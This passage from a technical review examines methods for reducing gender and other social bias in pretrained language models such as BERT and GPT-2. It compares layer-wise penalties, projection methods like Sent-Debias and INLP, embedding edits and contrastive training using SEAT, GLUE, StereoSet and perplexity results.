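
The table gives the results for penalties on all layers. The mean size is the average absolute value of the three SEAT effect sizes, and the last column averages the four GLUE tasks other than WNLI.

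| Model | Words penalised | SEAT-6 | SEAT-7 | SEAT-8 | Mean size | GLUE | GLUE without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None (original) | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 75.8 | 80.6 |
| | Target word | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 74.9 | 80.2 |
| | Every token | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| | Random choice | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 | 0.51 | 75.9 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa | None (original) | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 80.6 | 86.7 |
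| | Target word | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| | Every token | 1.27 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| | Random choice | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
| ALBERT | None (original) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 79.2 | 85.0 |
| | Target word | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| | Every token | 0.18 | −0.05 | −0.77 | 0.33 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| | Random choice | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
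| DistilBERT | None (original) | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 70.9 | 79.2 |
| | Target word | 0.70 | −0.83 | −0.66 | 0.73 | 71.5 | 78.8 |
| | Every token | 1.34 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 72.9 | 77.7 |
| | Random choice | 1.35 | 0.66 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| ELECTRA | None (original) | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| | Target word | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 73.6 | 77.5 |
| | Every token | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
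| | Random choice | 0.43 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.38 | 72.6 | 77.0 |

A negative effect size means that the association runs against the stereotype, but −0.83 is as strong an association as 0.83. Kaneko and Bollegala mark only positive values as significant, so their count of significant biases leaves out strong reversed associations. This makes DistilBERT look less biased than it is, because the target-word penalty reversed two associations and barely changed their average size.

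The target-word penalty did reduce bias in the other models where it was substantial. BERT's mean effect size fell by about a third, and its GLUE average fell by less than a point. RoBERTa and ALBERT showed much larger reductions in bias but lost about 12 points on GLUE. ELECTRA had little bias to remove.

### How far the results favour the target word

WNLI distorts the GLUE averages because its development set has only 71 items, according to *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023). Nearly half of the published WNLI results are 56.3%, or 40 items correct, probably because those models gave the same answer for every item.

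For BERT, the target-word setting scored 5.0 points higher on GLUE than the sentence setting. About half of that gap comes from nine WNLI items, and without WNLI the gap shrinks to 3.0 points. For DistilBERT, removing WNLI turns a 1.4-point lead for the sentence setting into a 1.0-point lead for the target-word setting.

BERT's remaining gap is probably real, since it scored about 3 points lower in the sentence setting on both paraphrases and similarity, and nearly 6 points lower on RTE. But Kaneko and Bollegala give only one figure per setting and don't report how much results vary between training runs.

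The next table gives the results for penalties on only one layer. In each cell, the first number is the mean size of the SEAT effects and the second is the GLUE average without WNLI.

| Model | Last layer, target word | Last layer, every token | First layer, target word | First layer, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.89 / 79.9 | 1.21 / 80.5 | 0.69 / 81.1 | 0.74 / 81.2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 / 72.5 | 0.87 / 69.2 | 0.65 / 72.0 | 0.68 / 71.9 |
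| ALBERT | 0.91 / 68.8 | 0.28 / 71.2 | 0.45 / 70.4 | 0.68 / 70.1 |
| DistilBERT | 0.84 / 78.8 | 1.06 / 80.1 | 0.77 / 79.3 | 0.78 / 79.3 |
| ELECTRA | 0.29 / 77.4 | 0.41 / 78.1 | 0.25 / 77.5 | 0.27 / 77.8 |

The target-word penalty has a lower mean effect size than the whole-sentence penalty in 14 of the 15 comparisons across both tables, though some of the margins are tiny, especially at the first layer. The overall result is a little surprising, because SEAT scores a vector for the whole sentence and one might expect a penalty on the whole sentence to do better.

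On GLUE, excluding WNLI, the target-word penalty gives better results than the whole-sentence penalty in only 7 of the 15 comparisons. It does better in four of the five models when applied to all layers, but worse in four of the five when applied only to the last layer. The main reason to penalise only the target word is therefore that this reduces SEAT scores more reliably.

### What the random-word control shows

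RoBERTa's and ALBERT's average scores on five GLUE tasks fell by at least 11 points in every setting. With the recommended penalty, RoBERTa's score on the sentiment task fell from 93.8 to 78.1. Kaneko and Bollegala suspected that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose what they learned in pretraining.

In a control experiment, they picked the target and gendered words at random from the two lists combined, then trained with the same loss on all layers. This did roughly as much damage as debiasing did, leaving RoBERTa with a GLUE average of 66.5 and ALBERT with 66.7. The fine-tuning procedure itself, rather than the removal of gender information, probably caused most of the damage.

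*Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports a similar weakness in RoBERTa. Additional training on part of Wikipedia lowered its GLUE score even when the researchers left the text unchanged, and making the text gender-neutral lowered the score further. The Wikipedia text was much smaller than RoBERTa's original training data, and the researchers suggest that training on a small corpus made the model forget some of what it had learned.

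The control is less useful for judging the bias results, because its words still come from lists of gendered and stereotyped words. A random draw could make "she" a target and require it to be orthogonal to "nurse", which penalises the same association with their roles swapped. The control cut RoBERTa's SEAT-7 score from 1.34 to 0.40 and its SEAT-8 score from 1.01 to 0.39, although Kaneko and Bollegala describe it as ineffective on every model except BERT because the number of significant biases didn't fall. In BERT, it reduced the mean effect size slightly more than penalising every token did. A cleaner control would use words with no connection to gender, such as "river" and "table".

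### Why penalising more words might work less well

Kaneko and Bollegala's explanation is that the target-word loss gives "a more direct debiasing update", whereas the sentence loss adds up contributions from every token. This explanation needs more detail, because the sentence loss contains the whole target-word loss, and adding other terms doesn't weaken it. The gradient of the sentence loss includes the same pull on "nurse", plus many others.

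Penalties on the other words can still interfere with debiasing "nurse". Adam-type optimisers, the default in the software Kaneko and Bollegala used, rescale each update so that a larger gradient doesn't produce a proportionally larger step. In a sentence of 25 tokens that contribute equally, "nurse" would account for only 4% of the penalty, so most of the change to the weights would come from words that had no gender stereotype to remove.

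Adding tokens also makes the penalty stronger relative to the term that protects the original model. If 25 tokens contribute equally, the penalty is 25 times as large, but its weight is still 0.2. Kaneko and Bollegala report one pair of weights for all their settings. An overly strong penalty may therefore partly explain why the sentence setting did worse on BERT's GLUE tasks. Huang and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, since equal values of λ were not equal treatments. Averaging the penalty over the tokens, or searching for the best weights separately in each setting, would test whether the penalty was too strong.

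Some of the extra pulls are also harmful in themselves. Pushing "window" away from both "she" and "he" removes whatever those words have in common, which could include grammatical information. If a sentence about a nurse contains the word "she", the sentence loss pushes "she" away from its own average vector, while the protective term pulls it back toward its original position. The filter that Kaneko and Bollegala describe excludes sentences with two gendered words or two stereotyped words, but doesn't clearly exclude sentences with one of each.

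### Which layers to penalise

The evidence for penalising all layers is more consistent. Applying the target-word penalty to all layers gives the lowest mean effect size in each of the five models. For RoBERTa, it is 0.23, compared with 0.65 for only the first layer and 0.74 for only the last. GLUE scores differ by less than 2 points between these choices.

This is partly because a penalty on the first layer trains only that layer and the embedding table beneath it. The layers above can still derive a gender association from the rest of the sentence, much as they did when Bordia and Bowman penalised the table.

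A penalty on the last layer's state at "nurse" affects the weights in every layer, but nothing else in the encoder uses that state. The final state at the classification token, which often serves as the sentence vector, gets its information about "nurse" from the layer below. The penalty therefore changes the sentence vector only indirectly, through weights that the two positions share. This could be why the last-layer penalty left BERT's mean effect size at 0.89, above the original 0.68.

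Kaneko and Bollegala also ran SEAT on the hidden states of every layer and averaged the results. Penalising all layers was best or tied for best in each model. The advantage was large in ALBERT, where the average SEAT-6 score was 0.46 with all layers penalised, 0.54 with the first and 1.15 with the last, but there was almost no advantage in BERT. The paper doesn't report these averages for the original models, and positive and negative scores in different layers can cancel out.

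As in the comparison between scopes, part of the advantage of penalising all 12 layers could come from the penalty's strength, because a penalty summed over 12 layers is larger than a penalty on one. Kaneko and Bollegala also did not test the middle layers on their own, although later studies of GPT-style models found that sentiment and upcoming words were easiest to read from those layers.

### The inference test

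SEAT measures only the geometry of the vectors, so Kaneko and Bollegala also tested whether the recommended setting changed BERT's decisions. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They then gave it pairs such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel". The right answer is always neutral, because an accountant may or may not be a man.

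Net neutral is the average probability the model assigns to the neutral answer. Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the model's top answer, and the third measure is the share for which the model assigns neutral a probability of at least 0.7. All figures are percentages.

| BERT model | Net neutral | Fraction neutral | Neutral at 0.7 or above | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
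| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Target-word penalty, all layers | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 80.7 |
| Random-word control | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| Earlier projection method, first layer | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 | 80.8 |

The penalty raised net neutral by 5.5 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but the random-word control raised it by 3.5 points, nearly two thirds as much. Some of the control's gain may come from the gendered words in it, and some may be a general effect of the extra training, which could make the model more likely to answer "neutral".

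Kaneko and Bollegala cite the last row as further evidence for treating all layers. The evidence is weak because the earlier method in that row removes a gender direction by projection, so it differs from theirs in more than the choice of layer. The earlier method also has the highest fraction neutral. Kaneko and Bollegala didn't run the inference test on the sentence setting, so the ranking of the two scopes depends on SEAT and GLUE alone.

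### Later tests of the method

No later study seems to have published a perplexity for this method. Meade and colleagues measured pseudo-perplexity for several other debiasing methods, but not this one. The nearest substitute is in *MABEL*, which used StereoSet's gender items to test the debiased BERT that Kaneko and Bollegala had released.

The debiased model's language-modelling score was 85.4, slightly above the original BERT's 84.2. This score measures only whether the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one, but a badly damaged model would have done worse. The term that keeps hidden states near the original therefore seems to have protected word prediction, at least by this coarse measure. The stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal, barely improved, from 60.3 to 59.4. On CrowS-Pairs, another test that compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, the score moved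 slightly away from 50, from 57.3 to 58.0, a difference of about two items.

On eight GLUE tasks, excluding WNLI, the released model averaged 79.4 against 81.8 for the original. Most of the loss came from paraphrase detection and RTE, where it scored about 8 points lower on each. On the inference test, net neutral rose from 79.9 to 85.8, close to Kaneko and Bollegala's result. Two years later, *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) reused *MABEL*'s StereoSet figures for this method instead of running a new test.

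GLUE scores may also understate the damage, because many GLUE items contain no words that the penalty affects. In their 2023 paper, Kaneko and colleagues applied the method to BERT and separately scored the items that do contain such words. Averaged over the eight tasks other than WNLI, the model lost 0.1 points on all items, 0.4 on items with occupation words and 0.5 on items with female words. The researchers debiased the model during fine-tuning for each task, which may be why it lost so much less than the released model did.

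The method also works on associations other than gender. Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, replaced the gendered words with words for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence, and the stereotyped words with personal names common in different ethnic groups. They penalised the target word at all layers of BERT. They tried other weights near 0.2, but 0.2 still worked best. The penalty weakened stereotyped associations even for names left out of training, and they report no harm to performance on the same five GLUE tasks.

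Fine-tuning a debiased model may undo some of the debiasing. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) applied the target-word penalty and two other debiasing methods to seven masked language models and found that the models relearned social biases from the fine-tuning data.

Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues (2023), in *FineDeb*, combined the two levels in one loss. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in one word, such as "Muslim" or "Christian". Their loss compares the difference between the two sentence vectors with the difference between the two words' hidden states, and penalises any mismatch. The loss is zero whenever the two differences are equal, even if both are large, so it doesn't require the model to treat the groups alike.

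In BERT, this loss reduced the StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 60.3 to 53.3, much more than Kaneko and Bollegala's penalty did. But the language-modelling score fell from 84.2 to 77.7, even though Saravanan and colleagues then retrained the output layer on news articles. Retraining that layer without the debiasing step gave 85.0, so debiasing caused the drop. Their loss has no term that keeps the hidden states near the original ones, which may explain both the stronger debiasing and the greater damage to language modelling.

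## Removing a bias direction from sentence representations

A developer can also remove bias from a sentence's representation without retraining the model. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Sent-Debias, which finds the directions along which sentence vectors differ by gender and subtracts each vector's projection onto them. In later tests, Sent-Debias barely affected word prediction in BERT but more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity.

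A projection still provides evidence about sentence-level penalties, because it shows what happens when a component is removed and the rest of the model can't adapt. A penalty on the same component would probably reduce fluency less, as it did for word embeddings, but it would also remove less of the component.

### How Sent-Debias finds the direction

Liang and colleagues start with ten pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". They collect natural sentences containing these words from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television comedy *Friends* and spoken opinion videos. They swap the gendered word in each sentence to create a counterpart, so "his fans walked out" becomes "her fans walked out".

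The encoder turns every sentence into a vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the first few become the bias subspace. The vectors need centring first, and the result depends heavily on how this is done. Suppose each vector has one coordinate for gender and one for topic:

| Topic | Version with "boy" | Version with "girl" |
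|---|---|---|
| Coding | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| Playground | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) |

Subtracting each pair's midpoint leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both topics, so PCA returns the gender direction. The published formula instead subtracts the average of all male sentences from each male sentence, and does the same for female sentences. That leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), so PCA returns the topic direction. The formula probably contains a notation error, because the word-level method that Liang and colleagues adapted centres each pair separately. But a developer who implemented it as written would remove topic information instead of gender information.

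The last step is the subtraction. For a sentence vector *h* and perpendicular bias directions *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>k</sub>, each of length 1,

new *h* = *h* − Σ (*h* · *v*<sub>j</sub>) *v*<sub>j</sub>

With the gender direction (1, 0), the vector (0.8, 2) becomes (0, 2).

Liang and colleagues remove the bias direction from the representation of every sentence, including ones such as "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning. They would prefer to change only neutral sentences but have no reliable way to identify them.

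### Effects on sentence vectors

Removing the gender subspace reduced BERT's average absolute effect size on six SEAT gender tests from 0.354 to 0.256, though on one test the effect grew and changed sign, from 0.108 to −0.437. In ELMo, an older recurrent encoder, the average barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.333. The remaining effects suggest that some gender information lies outside the subspace, but even a small leftover difference can produce a sizeable SEAT effect.

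Liang and colleagues also compared debiasing words with debiasing sentences:

| Sentence vector | Average SEAT effect size |
|---|---|
| BERT's pooled output, no debiasing | 0.354 |
| Average of debiased BERT word vectors | 0.861 |
| Average of debiased FastText word vectors | 0.565 |
| Pooled output, subspace from simple templates | 0.298 |
| Pooled output, subspace from natural sentences | 0.256 |

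They conclude that debiasing the words alone is not enough. However, the two word-level rows also use an average as the sentence vector instead of BERT's pooled output, and the paper gives no score for those averages before debiasing, so the high scores could come from the averaging. The comparison between templates and natural sentences is fairer, and it slightly favours natural sentences. Using more sentences, or sentences from more sources, also tended to lower the effect sizes.

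Liang and colleagues re-estimated the subspace after fine-tuning BERT for each classification task and subtracted it just before the classifier. BERT's scores fell modestly, from 92.7 to 89.1 for sentiment, from 57.6 to 55.4 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and from 91.3 to 90.6 for matching questions with answers. These experiments don't measure fluency, because BERT doesn't use its pooled output to fill in blanks, and the paper reports no perplexity.

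### The fluency results for BERT and GPT-2

Meade and colleagues supplied the missing measurement for Sent-Debias and for iterative nullspace projection (INLP), another projection method from 2020.

INLP finds its directions with linear classifiers instead of PCA. It trains a classifier to predict gender from sentence vectors, then projects the vectors into the classifier's nullspace, the part of the space perpendicular to every direction the classifier uses. That classifier can no longer predict gender from the projected vectors, but a new one may be able to using other directions, so INLP repeats both steps.

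For gender, Meade and colleagues sorted Wikipedia sentences by whether they contained a male word, a female word or neither, and sampled 10,000 of each. They trained 80 classifiers for BERT but only 10 for GPT-2, because more classifiers made GPT-2 unstable. A classifier with three classes can remove up to three directions, so INLP could have removed up to 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions and 30 of GPT-2's.

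The table shows results for gender in BERT-base and GPT-2 small. For BERT, perplexity means pseudo-perplexity. The ideal value is 50 for both StereoSet's stereotype score and the similar score from CrowS-Pairs.

| Model | Perplexity | Language-modelling score | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs | Average SEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.469 | 84.2 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 0.620 |
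| BERT, Sent-Debias | 4.483 | 84.2 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 0.434 |
| BERT, INLP | 6.152 | 80.6 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 0.204 |
| GPT-2 | 30.2 | 91.0 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 0.113 |
| GPT-2, Sent-Debias | 65.5 | 87.4 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 0.251 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 42.5 | 91.6 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 0.119 |

On StereoSet, less stereotyping went with worse prediction. Sent-Debias changed BERT's stereotype score by less than a point and barely worsened its predictions. It improved GPT-2's score by 6.6 points, the largest improvement in the table, but the probability GPT-2 gave the right next token fell to a geometric mean of 46% of its former value. Some of that improvement may reflect a worse model, since random guessing would also get the ideal score of 50.

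INLP raised perplexity by similar proportions in BERT (38%) and GPT-2 (41%), although it used eight times as many classifiers in BERT. GPT-2's language-modelling score improved slightly despite the higher perplexity. A projection can make all the probabilities less accurate without changing many of the rankings used to calculate this score.

Results on SEAT, which tests for bias in sentence vectors, are also mixed. Debiasing GPT-2's sentence vectors more than doubled its average effect size, but none of the original model's effects was statistically significant, so there was little evidence of bias to remove.

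Neither Sent-Debias nor INLP worked as well on other biases as on gender. For race, both made BERT's StereoSet score slightly worse. INLP left GPT-2's race score unchanged, while Sent-Debias improved it by 2.5 points and improved GPT-2's religion score by 3.6 points.

### Why GPT-2 lost more than BERT

Liang and colleagues estimated the subspace from BERT's pooled output. Meade and colleagues instead used the average of all the token states in the last layer, for both BERT and GPT-2, according to their appendix. The appendix does not describe how they applied the projection when a model predicts words. They most likely subtracted the component from the final hidden state at every position, and the explanation below assumes this.

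In GPT-2, nothing but the unembedding matrix comes after that state. If *o*<sub>a</sub> and *o*<sub>b</sub> are the output vectors of two candidate words, removing direction *v* changes the gap between their scores directly:

change in (score of *a* − score of *b*) = −(*h* · *v*) × *v* · (*o*<sub>a</sub> − *o*<sub>b</sub>)

If the hidden state's component along *v* is 5 and two words' output vectors differ by 0.2 along *v*, removing that component shifts the gap between the words' scores by 1, which changes the odds between them by a factor of 2.7. BERT has another trained layer, with its own normalisation, between the final hidden state and the word scores, and that layer could offset some of the change.

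The component along the estimated gender direction can be large even in sentences that have nothing to do with gender. Vectors in models like GPT-2 tend to point in broadly similar directions, so they share a large common component. If the estimated gender direction overlaps with this common component, the projection removes part of it from every vector, and the output layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

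One remedy is to set the component along the bias direction to a typical value instead of zero. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) calls this affine editing and notes that it can disrupt a model less. Suppose the component averages 5.5 in male sentences and 4.5 in female ones. Setting it to 5 everywhere removes the gender difference as completely as setting it to 0, but moves each state by about 0.5 instead of 5.

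The difference between the two perplexity measures also widens the gap. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides and often gives the right word a probability close to 1. If a projection divides the odds of the right word by 2.7, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.77 and the loss rises by 0.16. A probability of 0.1, which is more typical of left-to-right prediction, falls to 0.04 and the loss rises by 0.93.

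Results for other models fit this account. Sent-Debias for gender changed the language-modelling score by less than a point in RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are masked models like BERT. But removing the race direction from GPT-2 raised its language-modelling score slightly, so the damage depends on what else lies along the removed direction as well as on architecture.

In *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) compared projection at different locations in BERT, applying it to the final sentence vector, the classification token in the last layer, every token in the layer before it, or vectors inside the attention mechanism. They also tried a soft projection, which removes part of each component in proportion to how much of the gender variation that direction explains, so a direction that explains 60% of the variation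 loses 60% of its component.

Dawkins and colleagues found that projection could reduce bias both in BERT's judgements of whether one sentence follows another and in a version of BERT fine-tuned for inference. Reducing bias in one did not reliably reduce it in the other, and they recommend choosing the settings separately for each task. They did not test word prediction.

### Changing only the occupation embeddings

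Liu and colleagues included the gender-equalizing loss in their comparison of GPT-2 models. They argue that debiasing harms a model when it changes the transformer layers, and their alternative changes only the embeddings of occupation words.

Their argument separates two sources of bias. Let *Y* be the probability that the model chooses "he" over "she" after a text about a nurse, *x* the current embedding of "nurse", and *k* the current transformer layers. Unbiased versions would be *x*<sub>0</sub> and *k*<sub>0</sub>. Then

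total bias = [*Y*(*x*, *k*) − *Y*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *k*)] + [*Y*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *k*) − *Y*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *k*<sub>0</sub>)]

The first bracket is the bias due to the embedding, and the second is the bias due to the layers. If the three values of *Y* are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the total bias of −0.3 consists of −0.2 from the embedding and −0.1 from the layers. Liu and colleagues propose removing the embedding bias and leaving the layers unchanged. They say this will not degrade performance.

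The equation doesn't prove that, because it adds and subtracts the same term. It holds for any model, including one whose layers work badly with the new embedding, as happened with Lu and colleagues' LSTM.

The training procedure doesn't isolate the first bracket either. Because *x*<sub>0</sub> is unknown, Liu and colleagues replace *Y*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *k*) with 0.5, the value for a model with no bias anywhere. In the example, training would move *Y* from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the new embedding would have to cancel the layers' bias as well as its own.

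For each occupation, GPT-2 first writes 500 short texts that begin with the word, contain no gendered words and reach a point where "he" and "she" each have a probability above 0.08. The program then adjusts the occupation's embedding *x̂* to minimise

Σ (*p*<sub>he</sub> log *p*<sub>he</sub> + *p*<sub>she</sub> log *p*<sub>she</sub>) + α × (distance between *x̂* and *x*)²

where the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 and α is 1,000. The first part is lowest when both are 0.5, and the second keeps the embedding near its original position. The loss therefore depends on the model's output, like Qian and colleagues' loss, but training can change only a few rows of the embedding table.

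Changing those few rows can still affect other text. GPT-2 splits "jeweler" and "entertainer" into pieces that end in the same token, which also appears in many unrelated words. Liu and colleagues set that token's embedding to the average of its debiased versions. GPT-2 also uses the same embedding table to score possible next words, so changing an entry alters the output layer as well as the input.

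The table gives their perplexities on WikiText-2.

| GPT-2 version | Original | Occupation embeddings only | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (117 million parameters) | 25.2 | 26.3 | 2.67 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 6.73 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Medium (345 million) | 18.5 | 36.9 | 157.6 | 1.68 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Large (774 million) | 16.4 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| XL (1.56 billion) | 14.8 | 15.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 |

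The embedding method raised perplexity only a little in three of the four models but doubled it in the medium one, which contradicts the claim that the method leaves performance intact. Sent-Debias did about as well in the two larger models, with very slightly lower perplexity in the large model (16.47 against 16.53) and slightly higher perplexity in the XL one.

The evidence on fairness is thin. On StereoSet items about gender and occupation, the embedding method moved the stereotype score from 52.1 to 50.0 in the large model and from 55.1 to 51.0 in the XL model. With Sent-Debias, the scores were 54.0 and 54.9. Nearly all the language-modelling scores for these items correspond to whole numbers of items out of 57, which suggests a very small test set. If so, the embedding method's improvement came from one item in the large model and two in the XL model.

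Liu and colleagues also report that their method did best on two SEAT tests in the small model, with effect sizes of 0.1377 and 0.0029. Meade and colleagues report 0.138 and 0.003 for the same model without debiasing. The method seems to have left these scores unchanged, perhaps because the tests, which compare names and gendered words with career and family words, contain few occupations.

### Two results for the same method and model

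The perplexity of small GPT-2 with Sent-Debias is 65.5 in one paper and 267 billion in the other. Differences in the test text can't explain this, because both papers used WikiText-2 (Meade and colleagues used a tenth of it) and report similar perplexities for the original model, 30.2 and 25.2 respectively.

The higher figure is also far worse than random guessing, so the model must be confidently wrong. Removing a few directions should not normally cause this. INLP and the gender-equalizing loss failed in the same two smaller models, which again suggests a fault in how the experiments handled those models.

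The two teams used different programs. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy reused Liang and colleagues' original code, while Liu and colleagues credit the code from *RedditBias*. Small differences in such code can have large effects. For example, the subtraction works only if the direction has length 1. If its length were 10 and the program did not correct for this, a component of 1 would become −99 instead of 0. Neither paper contains evidence that this mistake occurred.

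The GLUE scores in Liu and colleagues' paper do not help to find the fault. Their averages for small GPT-2 are 73.01 for the original model, 73.06 with INLP and 72.63 with Sent-Debias, identical to Meade and colleagues' figures. Liu and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper. If so, the scores come from different debiased models than the ones with the enormous perplexities.

The results for the small and medium models are therefore poor evidence that changing embeddings preserves fluency better than changing sentence representations. The figure of 65.5 from Meade and colleagues is more plausible, but it comes from one implementation on one small model.

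### Projections and hidden-state edits in larger models

Both projections are still common baselines. *BiasEdit* (2025) tested them on GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 3 and Mistral. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applied them to the last hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter Aya-expanse. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) included them in a study that covered Llama-2-7B.

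*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) tested Sent-Debias and INLP on seven models, including GPT-2 and two 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. For gender, Sent-Debias lowered the average StereoSet language-modelling score from 87.5 to 86.9, and INLP raised it by 0.1. These small changes don't rule out larger losses of fluency in individual models. In Meade and colleagues' tests of GPT-2, perplexity more than doubled after debiasing, while the same score fell by only 3.6 points.

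Drechsel and Herbold's own method uses gradients to learn which weights to change. For gender, using it with INLP gave the best combined bias ranking but lowered language modelling performance by 0.4 points. For race and religion, no method significantly improved SEAT scores.

*Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, October 2025) gives a much more pessimistic assessment of changing hidden states. Xia tested the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hidden-layer method shifted the states at layer 16 using the average difference in hidden states between 500 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts, rather than using a projection. At all four shift strengths tested, 97% of the outputs were invalid.

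An answer counted as "invalid" if the model did not choose A, B or C, so the figure does not measure fluency in ordinary text. Xia also restricted the rival methods to likely tokens to keep their answers valid, and the hidden-layer method evidently had no equally effective restriction. The lowest strength tested was 1, and a weaker shift might have worked. Xia blames a conflict with the models' safety training, but did not test models without that training.

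Xia's alternative adjusts the output scores. The model processes each question twice, with and without a piece of context that encourages a stereotype. The simpler version, called Static, then computes

new score = score with context − γ × (score with context − score without context)

and chooses from the 20 tokens that scored highest with the context. The second version, Dynamic, finds the layer where the context changes the model's predictions most, averages the hidden states of the context there, and penalises each token according to how closely it relates to that average. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer from the Llama model on StereoSet.

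| Method | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With context | 61.5 | 36.5 | 1.7 |
| Context removed | 18.5 | 77.3 | 4.2 |
| Static, γ = 1 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 9.6 |
| Static, γ = 2 | 16.5 | 61.4 | 19.5 |
| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4 | 68.4 | 7.6 |
| Dynamic, γ = 20 | 16.6 | 57.6 | 23.6 |

Invalid answers stayed below 3% throughout, but answers became less relevant, and at the strongest setting nearly a quarter were unrelated to the question. Xia counts every anti-stereotyped answer as a success, whereas StereoSet's designers consider an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers ideal. By that standard, the Dynamic method at γ = 5 made the imbalance larger and reversed it to favour anti-stereotyped answers.

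Deleting the context gave fewer stereotyped and fewer unrelated answers than Dynamic at γ = 5. With γ = 1, the Static formula reduces to the scores without the context, but the two have different results in the table, and the paper doesn't explain why. In many uses, the context can't be deleted because the answer depends on it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found that adding realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company's culture, brought back race and gender bias of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests.

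Changing hidden states doesn't always make a model of this size collapse. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) converts Llama-2-7B's final hidden state from one gender to the other. Overwriting the state moved the next-word probabilities towards the target gender in 99.2% of cases but made longer texts worse. A residual version, which adds a change to the original state instead of replacing it, removed every observed marker of the original gender and kept perplexity close to that of the untouched model. However, the task was to switch gender, not to equalise it. Llama-2-7B also lacks the chat training of Xia's models, so the result doesn't show whether that training makes hidden states more fragile.

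## Training paired sentences to have matching representations

Contrastive debiasing trains a network to give a sentence and its gender-swapped copy similar vectors while keeping the vectors of unrelated sentences apart. Projection removes a few directions that must be estimated beforehand. Contrastive training does not need these estimates and can, in principle, remove gender information that no single direction captures.

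Most evidence on how much this training reduces fluency comes from StereoSet's language-modelling score, because these papers rarely report perplexity. Nearly all the methods that kept that score high included word-prediction training at the same time.

### How the contrastive loss works

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *FairFil*, pair a sentence such as "He is good at playing his basketball" with a copy in which "she" and "her" replace the male words. In a batch of *N* pairs, let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the vector of sentence *i* and *d*′<sub>i</sub> the vector of its copy. The loss for that sentence is

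loss = −log [ exp(*g*(*d*<sub>i</sub>, *d*′<sub>i</sub>)) / ((1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*g*(*d*<sub>i</sub>, *d*′<sub>j</sub>))) ]

where *g* scores how well two vectors match. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the true pair or by lowering the scores of the mismatched ones.

Suppose a batch has four pairs, and the true copy scores 3 while the others score 0. The loss is then −1.25, close to the lowest possible value of −log 4, or −1.39. If the network gave every sentence the same vector, all four scores would be equal and the loss would rise to 0. A loss that measured only the distance between each sentence and its copy would be at its minimum in that case, so the mismatched pairs are needed to prevent this collapse.

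However, the loss can leave a gender difference between the paired vectors, because the pull on a pair almost vanishes once the true copy is easy to pick out. The pull is proportional to 1 minus the true copy's share of the total, and in the example that share is already 87%. *TriCon-Fair* (2025), a sentence-level method tested on models from BERT to Llama-2-7B, gives the pull and the push separate gradients and margins. It also adds an ordinary language-modelling loss.

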